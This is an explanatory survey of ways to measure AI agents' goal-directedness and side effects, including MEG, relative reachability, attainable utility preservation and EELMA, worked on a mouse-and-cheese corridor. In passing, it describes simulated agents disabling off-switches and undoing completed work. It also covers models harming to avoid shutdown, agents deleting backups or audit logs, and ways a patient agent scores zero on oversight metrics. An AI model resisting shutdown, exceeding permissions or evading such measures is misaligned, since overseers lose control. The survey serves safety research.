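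Suppose an agent has to choose one of four folders, one of which contains the right invoice. It picks the right folder 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the right folder is worth 1 and the others 0, the Boltzmann policy with β = ln 7, or about 1.95, has exactly these probabilities. The average log probability of the agent's choices is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.1 = −0.94, compared with −1.39 for a guess, so MEG is 0.45 nats. An agent that always found the right folder would score 1.39. (The mouse in the corridor has only two options, so its maximum is 0.69.)

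MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. First, it does not depend on the units of utility. If cheese is worth 2 instead of 1, the best-fitting β is half as large and the score stays the same. In some older methods of inferring goals from behaviour, changing the units alone would make the mouse look more strongly directed at the cheese.

The score ranges from zero, for an agent that chooses completely at random, to the sum of log k over all the decisions, for an agent that always takes the only best option. The maximum grows with the length of the task because a longer task offers more evidence, so a score of 5 nats might be nearly perfect in one task and poor in another.

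An agent that can't influence an outcome has zero MEG towards it, because every policy has the same average success. The most random policy with that success chooses actions uniformly at random, so assuming the agent has that goal predicts its actions no better than guessing.

Influence alone doesn't raise MEG. The toddler who presses lift buttons at random has an effective empowerment of 6 bits but a MEG of zero towards every floor. The resident who always goes home to the twelfth floor has a MEG of 6 bits towards that floor, the highest possible with 64 buttons, even though her effective empowerment is zero.

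MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high on getting the cheese as one that always runs towards it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour just as well. Similarly, an agent that approves every fraudulent invoice and rejects every genuine one gets the same score for "pay only genuine invoices" as a perfect clerk. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident. For anyone who wants to tell the two cases apart, as an overseer certainly would, they suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

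### When nobody knows the goal

When an overseer has no particular goal to test, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a whole class of utility functions, such as those that depend on certain variables. For a variable with two values, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, they need to consider only three kinds of utility function, in which the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent. For larger problems, they train a neural network to represent the utility function that best predicts the agent's behaviour. Training may not find the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest MEG.

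The method was tested on a simulated grid of 40 squares, where the agent has to reach a goal in the far corner without the wind blowing it over a cliff. With one goal square, an optimal policy scored 37.8 nats towards the true goal. With four, it scored only 18.9, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the goal. When the method had to find the goal itself, the score hardly changed, from 34.3 with one goal square to 35.4 with four. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the reward function's predicted its behaviour better.

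The overseer doesn't always have to look far ahead. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG towards that state is at least as high as its MEG towards the outcome. An agent aiming at something next week will therefore also appear to aim at something tomorrow, provided the overseer's description of tomorrow covers every route by which the agent can affect next week's outcome.

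Choosing the variables is the hard part. If they include the agent's own actions, the score becomes trivial, because any agent whose behaviour never varies can be described as wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's MEG towards the text it writes would be uninformative. If the variables leave out what the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Logs alone are not enough to compute MEG, which also requires a way of finding out what other policies would have led to.

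MEG also depends on the situations in which the overseer has watched the agent. A broken lift panel that sends every passenger to the twelfth floor would get the same 6 bits as the resident, because "it is trying to reach the twelfth floor" predicts both perfectly. Kenton's definition distinguishes them because the resident would press a different button if she moved to the ninth floor, whereas the panel would still send people to the twelfth. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG on behaviour after interventions, which would combine the two approaches, but they leave this to future work.

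### Agents against devices

MEG compares a goal with pure chance, but a broken panel has a better explanation than either. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier set goals against mechanical explanations. They call a system a *device* if an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. Their method starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

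P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many candidate descriptions. In the test, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. In the device descriptions, it reacts to its last move and whatever is in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method gave odds of about a thousand to one that it was an agent. The method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps on a journey that needed 36. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the method classified it as a device with near certainty.

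A simple rule about turning predicts the wall-follower's moves as well as the goal of avoiding walls does. Without comparing the two, an observer might attribute that goal to the wall-follower because the goal predicts its moves better than chance.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer has included, and Orseau and colleagues describe it as a subjective probability. When the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed course for another, it looked like an agent only if the agent descriptions allowed for changes of mind. When it moved at random, neither kind of description fitted well, but the method had no third option and gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device. Kenton and colleagues say that the method struggles when a system has only a few possible behaviours, since a goal can't then be much simpler than a list of what the system does, and that it may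 mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it can't. Most of their objections are to MEG, and the first concerns goals that an agent can't reach. In a maze with no cheese, every strategy does equally well, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is searching for cheese. They take this to mean that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. They acknowledge in a footnote that MEG gives zero in such cases, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so it doesn't prove that the mouse has no goal.

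That is true, and it is consistent with how MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG. They say it measures the evidence for a goal, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't prove there is no goal. For example, a mouse's behaviour in an empty maze can't show whether it is hungry, so a test for hunger should put cheese in the maze.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If every choice leads to the same utility, MEG is zero by definition, however one draws the diagram. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model, but the answer changes only if the goal includes something the mouse can affect, such as how soon it falls in. They suggest that a score adjusted for the agent's capabilities, like the one Everitt and colleagues designed for language models,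 might deal with such cases.

Their objection that the same behaviour can fit both coarser and finer descriptions of a goal is harder to answer. Experiments can separate many of these descriptions, for example by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, or making the cheese edible only tomorrow, and seeing whether the mouse still comes. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation an overseer cares about, it makes little practical difference which is right.

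Such experiments have limits. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an experimenter who can design the agent's environments can in principle identify its goal. The result assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and Arghal and colleagues think language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. They also cite proofs by Bellot and colleagues that behaviour reveals less about an agent's goals when its internal picture of the world is inaccurate. For example, an agent that keeps putting invoices in the wrong folder may be trying to put them there, or it may have mistaken that folder for the right one.

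The last main objection concerns settings with several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice in a maze, each able to smell the cheese and watch the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's policy, so the diagram has loops. The known ways of solving such problems become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

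Holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the other's environment makes MEG computable again, but the score is then valid only while the first mouse's policy stays the same. Kenton's approach, unlike MEG, allows for loops between policies. It correctly finds two agents in a common type of learning system, where one component chooses actions and another supplies it with estimates of expected reward. With coarser variables, however, the same system is a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

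Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on choices the observer makes, and the researchers they criticise largely agree. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a "frame", and *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the objection by arguing that such a measure at least makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Many useful quantities are relative in this way. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the train or from the platform, but two people who measure from the same place will agree. Two overseers who use the same variables, candidate goals and behaviour should likewise compute the same MEG. It is also a matter of fact whether a goal that fits an agent's behaviour today predicts its behaviour tomorrow.

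The comparison with speed makes MEG look somewhat better than it is. Physicists have a formula for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, but there is no such formula for MEG, so an agent's score towards one set of variables is of little use for predicting its score towards another. This makes it hard to say how goal-directed an agent is in general, and an overseer comparing two agents has to use the same task and variables for both.

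Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They would prefer to run agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without ascribing goals to the agents. But an agent that keeps trying the same door may be persistent or stuck in a loop. To tell which, an observer has to decide what the agent might be trying to reach, then see whether it does something else when the door no longer leads there.

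## Theory of side effects: what counts as changing too much

An overseer who knows an agent's task can measure side effects by counting what else the agent changed, without guessing what it wants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible side effect. The paper therefore discusses a general penalty for changing the environment.

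"Changing the environment" is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues note that one can describe a spinning fan as either constant or constantly changing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) argue in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that everything an AI does or doesn't do moves particles around, and the differences spread over time, so every action changes everything at the finest level of detail. They propose describing the world by millions or billions of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and counting two worlds as the same if they agree on all of them.

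Small acts can still have large effects by luck. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day, and because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice, who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this high impact, since any trifle could have swung such a close election. They therefore compare probabilities instead of outcomes:

impact = max over w of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

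where w is one combination of values of the variables. If nobody could have predicted that apricots would favour Alice, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the impact is close to zero.

Measuring side effects requires a description of the world, something to compare it with (the *baseline*) and a way of weighing the differences (the *deviation measure*). *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that designers must also choose how large the penalty for side effects should be relative to the reward for the task. Overseers who only want to measure an agent do not need to make this choice.

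### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square. But eating sushi is irreversible, so a penalty for losing options relative to the starting state led the agent to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. An overseer who used this baseline to score an office agent would similarly, and wrongly, blame it for every email its colleagues sent while it was working.

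A baseline of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent's task is to rescue it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after rescuing it the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can reduce this penalty by then letting the vase break. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, many agents with this baseline took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back, which researchers call *offsetting*.

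*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Rescuing the vase then counts as a change only once, when it happens, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase still falling from a tall building, the method compares simulations of what would happen if the agent took the action and then stopped, and if it had stopped one step earlier.

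*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this *stepwise* baseline fails. An agent leaves the house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

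Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both examples of offsetting, or undoing an earlier action. But saving the vase was the agent's task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. Comparing states can't distinguish the two cases without information about the task. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to comparing against a baseline in which the agent never acts, and rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase stays safe. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being shut down. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

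Doing nothing can also be a drastic choice. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so under the stepwise baseline, spilling it while driving doesn't count as a side effect. Outside a simulation, someone also has to work out what would have happened without the agent's actions. An overseer can run a copy of a test server without the agent, but can't rerun a working day at a real company to see which invoices its staff would have paid.

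### Relative reachability

The simplest way to measure a change is to check whether the agent can return to the baseline state. But this gives every irreversible action the maximum score, so breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would then have no further reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen.

Krakovna and colleagues' solution in 2018 was *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

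d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It equals γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, and zero if there is no route. With γ = 1, only permanent losses count, while a smaller γ makes delays count too. Because of the "max", a state that has become easier to reach doesn't compensate for one that has become harder to reach.

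Suppose an agent can permanently delete any of three files. Each file either exists or doesn't, so there are eight possible states, all of which the agent can reach at the start. If it deletes one file, it can no longer reach the four states in which that file exists, so with γ = 1 the score is 4/8. If it deletes all three, it can reach only one state, and the score is 7/8. Moving a file to an archive scores zero if the agent can restore it.

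In another simulation, a box blocked the agent's path. Agents with this penalty took a slightly longer route and pushed the box aside, while agents with the simpler penalty pushed it into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. The simpler penalty gave agents no reason to take the longer route, because neither route let them return to the starting state.

The formula gives every state equal weight, although a payroll file may matter far more than a draft memo. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback. Without such judgements, a penalty can favour the more harmful choice. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant's controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it would choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen.

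### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. Their *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, each representing something the agent might have to do later. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these totals compared with doing nothing, which they write as ∅:

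penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward in training is then its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The scale is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The coefficient λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

An agent might have five auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing this step. AUP adds up the sizes of the changes in these values and divides by their original total, 50. Deleting a file makes one goal unattainable, so the penalty is 10, or 0.2 after scaling. Obtaining administrator rights raises the value of each goal to 14, so the penalty is 20, or 0.4 after scaling. AUP therefore penalizes obtaining the rights twice as much as deleting the file. Relative reachability would not penalize obtaining the rights, because it counts only losses.

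Turner and colleagues penalise gains in what an agent can attain, as well as losses, to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. If an agent is about to be shut down, doing nothing reduces what it can attain to zero, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain. In their simulations, the full method left the switch alone, while a version that penalised only losses disabled it. The method also has to look several steps ahead. Suppose staying on is worth 1 per step, which adds up to 250 over time with their discount factor γ of 0.996. If the agent will have one more chance to disable the switch after this step, doing nothing now leaves 249 attainable, so a comparison one step ahead gives a penalty of only 1.

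The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their small grid worlds. They say this works because the same events help or hinder many different goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves it.

### Options lost and gained

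Like empowerment, both measures are about options. At the start, the agent with three deletable files can reach eight possible outcomes, so its empowerment over three steps is 3 bits. This falls to 2 bits after one deletion and to zero after three. In this example, relative reachability rises as empowerment falls.

Empowerment and relative reachability can give different results, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can choose between and not on which ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent exchanged one set of reachable states for another of the same size, its empowerment could stay the same. Relative reachability would count the states the agent had lost.

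Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment directly, to discourage a cleaning robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, for example. They saw that this wouldn't quite work. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit of empowerment, and a penalised robot might break a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

All three measures, as defined here, describe the agent's own options. If an agent changes a shared password without telling its colleagues, it can still do everything it could before, but they can no longer log in. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the influence a bystander loses.

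### Damage as evidence of a goal

A penalty can restrain an agent in training without revealing what the agent is trying to do. The robot that knocks over the vase is only trying to move the box. Lindner and colleagues reserve the term "side effect" for changes that would occur even if the agent pursued its reward perfectly, which excludes damage caused by poor learning. An overseer who finds a backup missing usually can't make this distinction. The penalty would be the same whether the agent mistyped a file path, needed the disk space, or wanted to stop anyone from restoring an earlier version.

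To tell these agents apart, the overseer has to change the situation and run the agent again, as in the causal tests. If there is plenty of disk space, the agent that deleted the backup to free space will leave it alone. If the backup is in a different folder, the agent that wants to prevent a restore will look for it, while the one that mistypes paths will probably delete something else. The overseer could also withdraw the task and see whether the deletions continue. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) check their penalties in a similar way, by setting the task reward to zero, which should leave an agent no reason to depart from the baseline.

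Another approach is to vary how much the agent stands to lose. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) grades the threat to a model's goal separately from the harm the model could do to protect that goal. When the goal is to stay in operation, the threats range from ten minutes offline to permanent replacement. If a model did more damage as the threat grew, with everything else the same, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation for the damage.

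A record of low side-effect scores is weak evidence that an agent has no harmful goal. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set their billions of variables to whatever values it wanted, so their method has to catch the AI before then. A less powerful agent can wait. AUP would register the agent acquiring administrator rights, but if the company gave it those rights on its first day, waiting would neither increase nor reduce its options, and it would score zero on every measure described here, whatever its goal.

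### Impact and authorisation

Research on side effects in language model agents has mostly concerned testing, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One such test drops the idea of impact altogether. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on email, calendar and ticket tasks, defines *collateral damage* as the changes an agent makes that its user did not authorise:

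collateral damage = W \ A

W is the set of changes the agent successfully made. A is the set of changes it had permission to make, plus a few routine bookkeeping changes. The backslash means "those in W that are not in A".

This definition ignores the size of a change. If a user asks an agent to delete ten years of old records and it does exactly that, there is no collateral damage, although relative reachability would be high. If the user asks it to reply to a customer about an outage and it also comments on the internal ticket, the comment counts as collateral damage, however harmless. The paper explicitly says it measures noncompliance, not harm.

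Authorisation avoids the need for a baseline, since nobody has to work out what would have happened without the agent, but someone still has to decide what the user permitted. When a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and two emails match, the test treats A as empty, because the agent should ask which one the user means before sending anything. Other cases are less clear. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in details missing from their instructions while carefully controlling side effects, so the limits of a request are partly a matter of judgement.

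The definition also leaves out anything the agent only reads and any change that fails, though some of this behaviour matters to an overseer looking for goals. Under this definition, an agent causes no collateral damage if it searches its colleagues' private messages and then tries to delete the audit log but lacks permission.

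## The measures compared on one small example

The corridor with the cheese and the vase is small enough for every measure to be computed by hand. As before, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse sees it before making its one move, and going right breaks the vase. The comparison uses four mice, one at a time. The cheese-seeker always goes to the cheese, and the 80% mouse does so 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. The random mouse picks a side by chance, and the always-left mouse goes left every time.

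The figures in the table are worked out here from the definitions. All are in bits except the vases.

| | Cheese-seeker | 80% mouse | Random mouse | Always-left mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective empowerment, cheese's side in the state | 0 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective empowerment, cheese's side left out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEG for getting the cheese | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
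| MEG for being on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected broken vases per run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Empowerment depends on the outcomes a mouse can reach, not on what it does. All four mice can reach two outcomes, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates a short proof that an agent in a predictable world achieves its full empowerment by choosing one action for each reachable outcome and using those actions equally often. The random mouse does this, so its effective empowerment equals its empowerment.

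As with the lift buttons, each move has only one possible outcome, so effective empowerment equals the uncertainty about which move the mouse will make. Anyone who knows where the cheese is can predict the cheese-seeker and the always-left mouse with certainty, so both score zero. The 80% mouse scores 0.72 bits because its move remains uncertain.

MEG measures how well the assumption that the mouse wants the cheese predicts its moves. If the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the Boltzmann policy with β = ln 4 goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which matches the 80% mouse exactly. This policy gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.72 bits, which is 0.28 bits higher than the −1 from a coin toss. MacDermott and colleagues report this gain as 0.19 nats. The always-left mouse gets the cheese in half its runs, so assuming that it wants the cheese predicts its moves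 no better than a coin toss.

The vase count doesn't separate the cheese-seeker from the random mouse, since both go right half the time. The always-left mouse breaks no vases only because the vase is in the right-hand passage. If the vase were in the left-hand passage, this mouse would break one in every run, while the others would still average 0.5. A narrower count would exclude any vase that the mouse had to break to reach the cheese. With the vase on the right, the cheese-seeker would then score 0, the 80% mouse 0.1 and the random mouse 0.25. The always-left mouse would also score 0, even though it misses the cheese half the time.

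### Why two of the scores add up to one bit

Let q be the probability that a mouse goes to the cheese, and H(q) the entropy of that choice. For the first three mice in the table, with the cheese's side in the state:

effective empowerment = H(q)

MEG for the cheese = 1 − H(q)

The two scores add up to 1 bit because the same unpredictability raises one and lowers the other. An overseer who ranked the three mice by effective empowerment would therefore put the random mouse first. The cheese-seeker, which is the most goal-directed, would tie for last with the always-left mouse.

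For the always-left mouse, the two scores add up to zero rather than 1 bit, because its MEG was calculated by predicting its moves from the wrong goal. With "be on the left" as the goal, its MEG is 1 bit and the sum is 1 bit again.

A related trade-off exists between empowerment and plasticity, the extent to which observations influence actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* proves that when both are measured for one agent over the same stretch of time, their sum can't exceed a limit set by the length of that stretch and the numbers of possible actions and observations. In the corridor, plasticity is the information the cheese's side carries about the move, which is 1 bit for the cheese-seeker, 0.28 bits for the 80% mouse and zero for the other two. These values equal MEG for the cheese, because the cheese's side is the only thing a mouse can respond to.

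*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a two-state, two-action world that runs for many steps. The policy optimised for plasticity was deterministic, with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The policy with the most empowerment chose between the actions at random, with equal odds in one state and two-to-one odds in the other.

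### Leaving the cheese out of the state

Suppose the overseer's log records where the mouse starts and finishes, but not where the cheese is. Every run then has the same recorded starting state, and each of the first three mice goes left in half of its runs, so all three have an effective empowerment of 1 bit. This change in the log moves the cheese-seeker from the bottom of the ranking to joint first, although its behaviour is the same.

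The extra information comes from the cheese. Each mouse's new score is its old score plus its plasticity, which gives 0 + 1 for the cheese-seeker, 0.72 + 0.28 for the 80% mouse and 1 + 0 for the random mouse. The cheese-seeker causes its own final position, but whoever places the cheese decides what that position is.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* explains that, under the original form of empowerment, information about the starting situation can raise an agent's empowerment but never lower it. For example, suppose the log records only whether the mouse got the cheese. A mouse that knows which side the cheese is on can choose either outcome, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it doesn't know, going left and going right are equally likely to succeed, so it has zero. Effective empowerment, by contrast, can fall when the state includes more information,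 because a mouse's actual moves may depend on that information. Once the overseer knows where the cheese is, they learn nothing new from the cheese-seeker's move.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices that includes the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. In the corridor, the choice of what to log is enough to change the cheese-seeker's score from the minimum to the maximum.

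For a language model agent, the counterpart of the cheese's side is the user's request. If the request counts as part of the state, an agent that reliably does what each request calls for, always in the same way, will score close to zero. If the overseer leaves the request out and gives the agent many different ones, the same agent can score high. (Song and colleagues draw their agents' goals at random in their text games.)

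The score then depends on how varied the goals are as well as on the agent, so it can fall even though the cheese-seeker is just as competent. If the cheese is on the left in nine runs out of ten and the log omits its side, the cheese-seeker's effective empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.47. If the cheese is always on the left, the score falls to zero, and the cheese-seeker's runs are identical to those of the always-left mouse.

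MEG also depends on this variety. If the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, the always-left mouse gets it that often, and its MEG for the cheese rises from zero to 0.53 bits. That is higher than the 80% mouse's 0.28 bits, even though the always-left mouse ignores where the cheese is.

An overseer who wants a competent agent to score high on both measures has to include the request when computing MEG and omit it when computing effective empowerment. MacDermott and colleagues say that to capture the full goal-directedness of an agent that follows instructions, the variables its goal can refer to must include the instruction. "Put the mouse where the cheese is" can't be written as a goal about the mouse's position alone.

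### What the always-left mouse might want

The always-left mouse, like the broken lift panel, has the highest possible MEG for the place where it always ends up. It has the same score for keeping the vase intact, since in this corridor the two always go together. Abel, Barreto and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. They ask what makes such a goal meaningless, and conclude that the answer requires some principle beyond the behaviour itself.

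MEG provides a partial test. Complete indifference is consistent with anything a mouse does, but it predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, so MEG gives it a score of zero. "Be on the left" still passes the test because it predicts every move.

The problem gets worse if the overseer allows any goal that refers to the mouse's position and the cheese's side. The highest MEG is then 1 bit for the cheese-seeker and the always-left mouse, 0.28 bits for the 80% mouse and zero for the random mouse. Each value equals 1 bit minus that mouse's effective empowerment when the state includes the cheese's side. With so few restrictions on the goal, both scores measure only how predictable the mouse's move is.

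An overseer with an incomplete list of goals can make the opposite mistake and take a perfectly goal-directed mouse for a random one. The random mouse might be looking for an olive, which someone hides on a random side and nobody records. Its MEG for the cheese would still be zero, but its MEG for the olive would be 1 bit. Its effective empowerment would fall from 1 bit to zero once the state included the olive.

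### Why watching is not enough for the adaptation test

Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. We can't tell from the table, because the effects of going left and right don't change between runs. The cheese-seeker turns when the cheese moves, but "go to the cheese" is a single policy that covers both cases.

The cheese-seeker in the table could be a mouse that wants the cheese or one with a reflex that turns it towards the smell. An experimenter could tell them apart by rebuilding the corridor so that a mouse that turns left comes out on the right, and one that turns right comes out on the left. Once the mouse that wants the cheese has learned this, it will turn away from the smell to get the cheese, while the mouse with the reflex will keep turning towards the smell and miss every time.

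Changing how often the cheese appears on each side works for Kenton's mouse but wouldn't help here, because a mouse that can see the cheese should go to it whatever the odds.

In the same rebuilt corridor, a mouse that has always turned left will start turning right if it wants to be on the left or to protect the vase, but not if it turns left out of habit. The experimenter can then tell the two goals apart by moving the vase to the left-hand side.

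*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a similar problem with two simulated agents that always step in the same direction along a corridor. Either could be copying the other. Both explanations predict the same observations, so an observer who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after watching any number of runs. Forcing one agent to turn and seeing whether the other follows would show which one is copying.

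### Beyond one predictable step

Effective empowerment and MEG add up to 1 bit only if each move has its own certain outcome. On Kenton's icy floor, where the mouse slides to the wrong side a quarter of the time, empowerment falls to 0.19 bits. When the state includes the cheese's side, effective empowerment is 0 for the cheese-seeker, 0.12 for the 80% mouse, 0.19 for the random mouse and 0 for the always-left mouse. MEG for the cheese doesn't change, because it depends on the mouse's choices, not on where the mouse lands. The two scores still rank the first three mice in opposite orders. The always-left mouse breaks the vase in a quarter of its runs, although it never chooses to go right.

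The corridor also raises the random mouse's score, because both of its moves have an effect. Suppose instead that a mouse has 30 possible moves, and 28 of them bump it into a wall and leave it in place. The random mouse's effective empowerment falls to 0.42 bits, while the cheese-seeker still scores 1 bit if the log omits the cheese's side. Typing commands into a terminal is similar, since most strings of characters do nothing useful. In such a setting, a competent agent can outscore a random one, provided that its goals vary and the recorded state leaves them out.

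Longer tasks complicate the comparison further. Suppose the cheese is two steps away instead of one, and the log again omits which side it is on. The cheese-seeker then scores higher on the first step alone. Its first step carries 1 bit of information about where it will be after two steps, while the random mouse's first step carries only 0.5 bits, because its second step may take it back to the centre.

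But effective empowerment is an average over all the states an agent visits. After one step, the cheese-seeker's position already shows where it is going, so its second step adds no information. The random mouse's second step adds one bit. Over both steps, the cheese-seeker averages 0.5 bits and the random mouse 0.75, so the random mouse scores higher again.

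## Experiments that estimate the empowerment of language model agents

We can work out the mouse's empowerment by listing its moves and where they lead, but listing and counting are both impractical for an agent that works in free text. Song and colleagues therefore wrote EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), a program that estimates effective empowerment from the text of an agent's runs. They presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

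On the project's early web page, *EELMA*, the researchers proposed measuring the power of language model agents so that developers could monitor them for power-seeking. The published paper is mainly about capability, specifically whether agents with higher empowerment do better at tasks on average. It covers power-seeking chiefly in a case study of an agent logging in to a website.

### How EELMA works

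EELMA starts from records of many runs, 800 or more in the games described below. From these it draws triples, each made up of a state, the action the agent took there, and a later state from the same run, all in text form. The delay before the later state is random, as in the definition of effective empowerment.

A *text embedding model* converts text into a list of numbers. Developers train these models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so two descriptions of the same position in a maze should get similar lists. A small network trained on the agent's runs then reduces each list to 32 numbers.

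EELMA then learns two scores for how well a later state fits what came before. One uses the earlier state and the action, and the other uses only the earlier state. In this *contrastive* training, EELMA takes 256 triples at a time and adjusts both scores so that the later state that actually followed scores higher than the later states from other runs.

After enough training, the score with the action approximates log [P(s* | s, a) / P(s*)], and the score without it approximates log [P(s* | s) / P(s*)], each up to a constant. P(s*) is how common the later state is overall. It appears in both, so it drops out when we subtract one from the other:

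score with action − score without action ≈ log [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)]

Effective empowerment is an average of the right-hand side. EELMA's estimate for an agent is the average difference over all the agent's triples. Averaging over only the triples that contain a particular state or action gives an estimate for that state or action. EELMA requires no information about the agent's goal or whether the agent succeeded.

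Suppose an office agent clicks "Orders" on a menu page in half its runs and "Customers" in the other half. A few steps later, it sees an invoice in 80% of the "Orders" runs and 20% of the "Customers" runs, and a customer's address in the rest. Seeing an invoice after clicking "Orders" contributes log₂ (0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. Seeing an address after clicking "Orders" contributes log₂ (0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits, because an address is less likely after "Orders" than it is overall. The average over all runs is 0.28 bits.

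Single moments can therefore have negative scores even if the estimator is perfect. True averages can't be negative, because mutual information is never negative, but EELMA's estimated averages sometimes are. Song and colleagues attribute this to limited data and error in the learned scores. They say that comparing scores is still useful where EELMA's estimates are known to track the true values.

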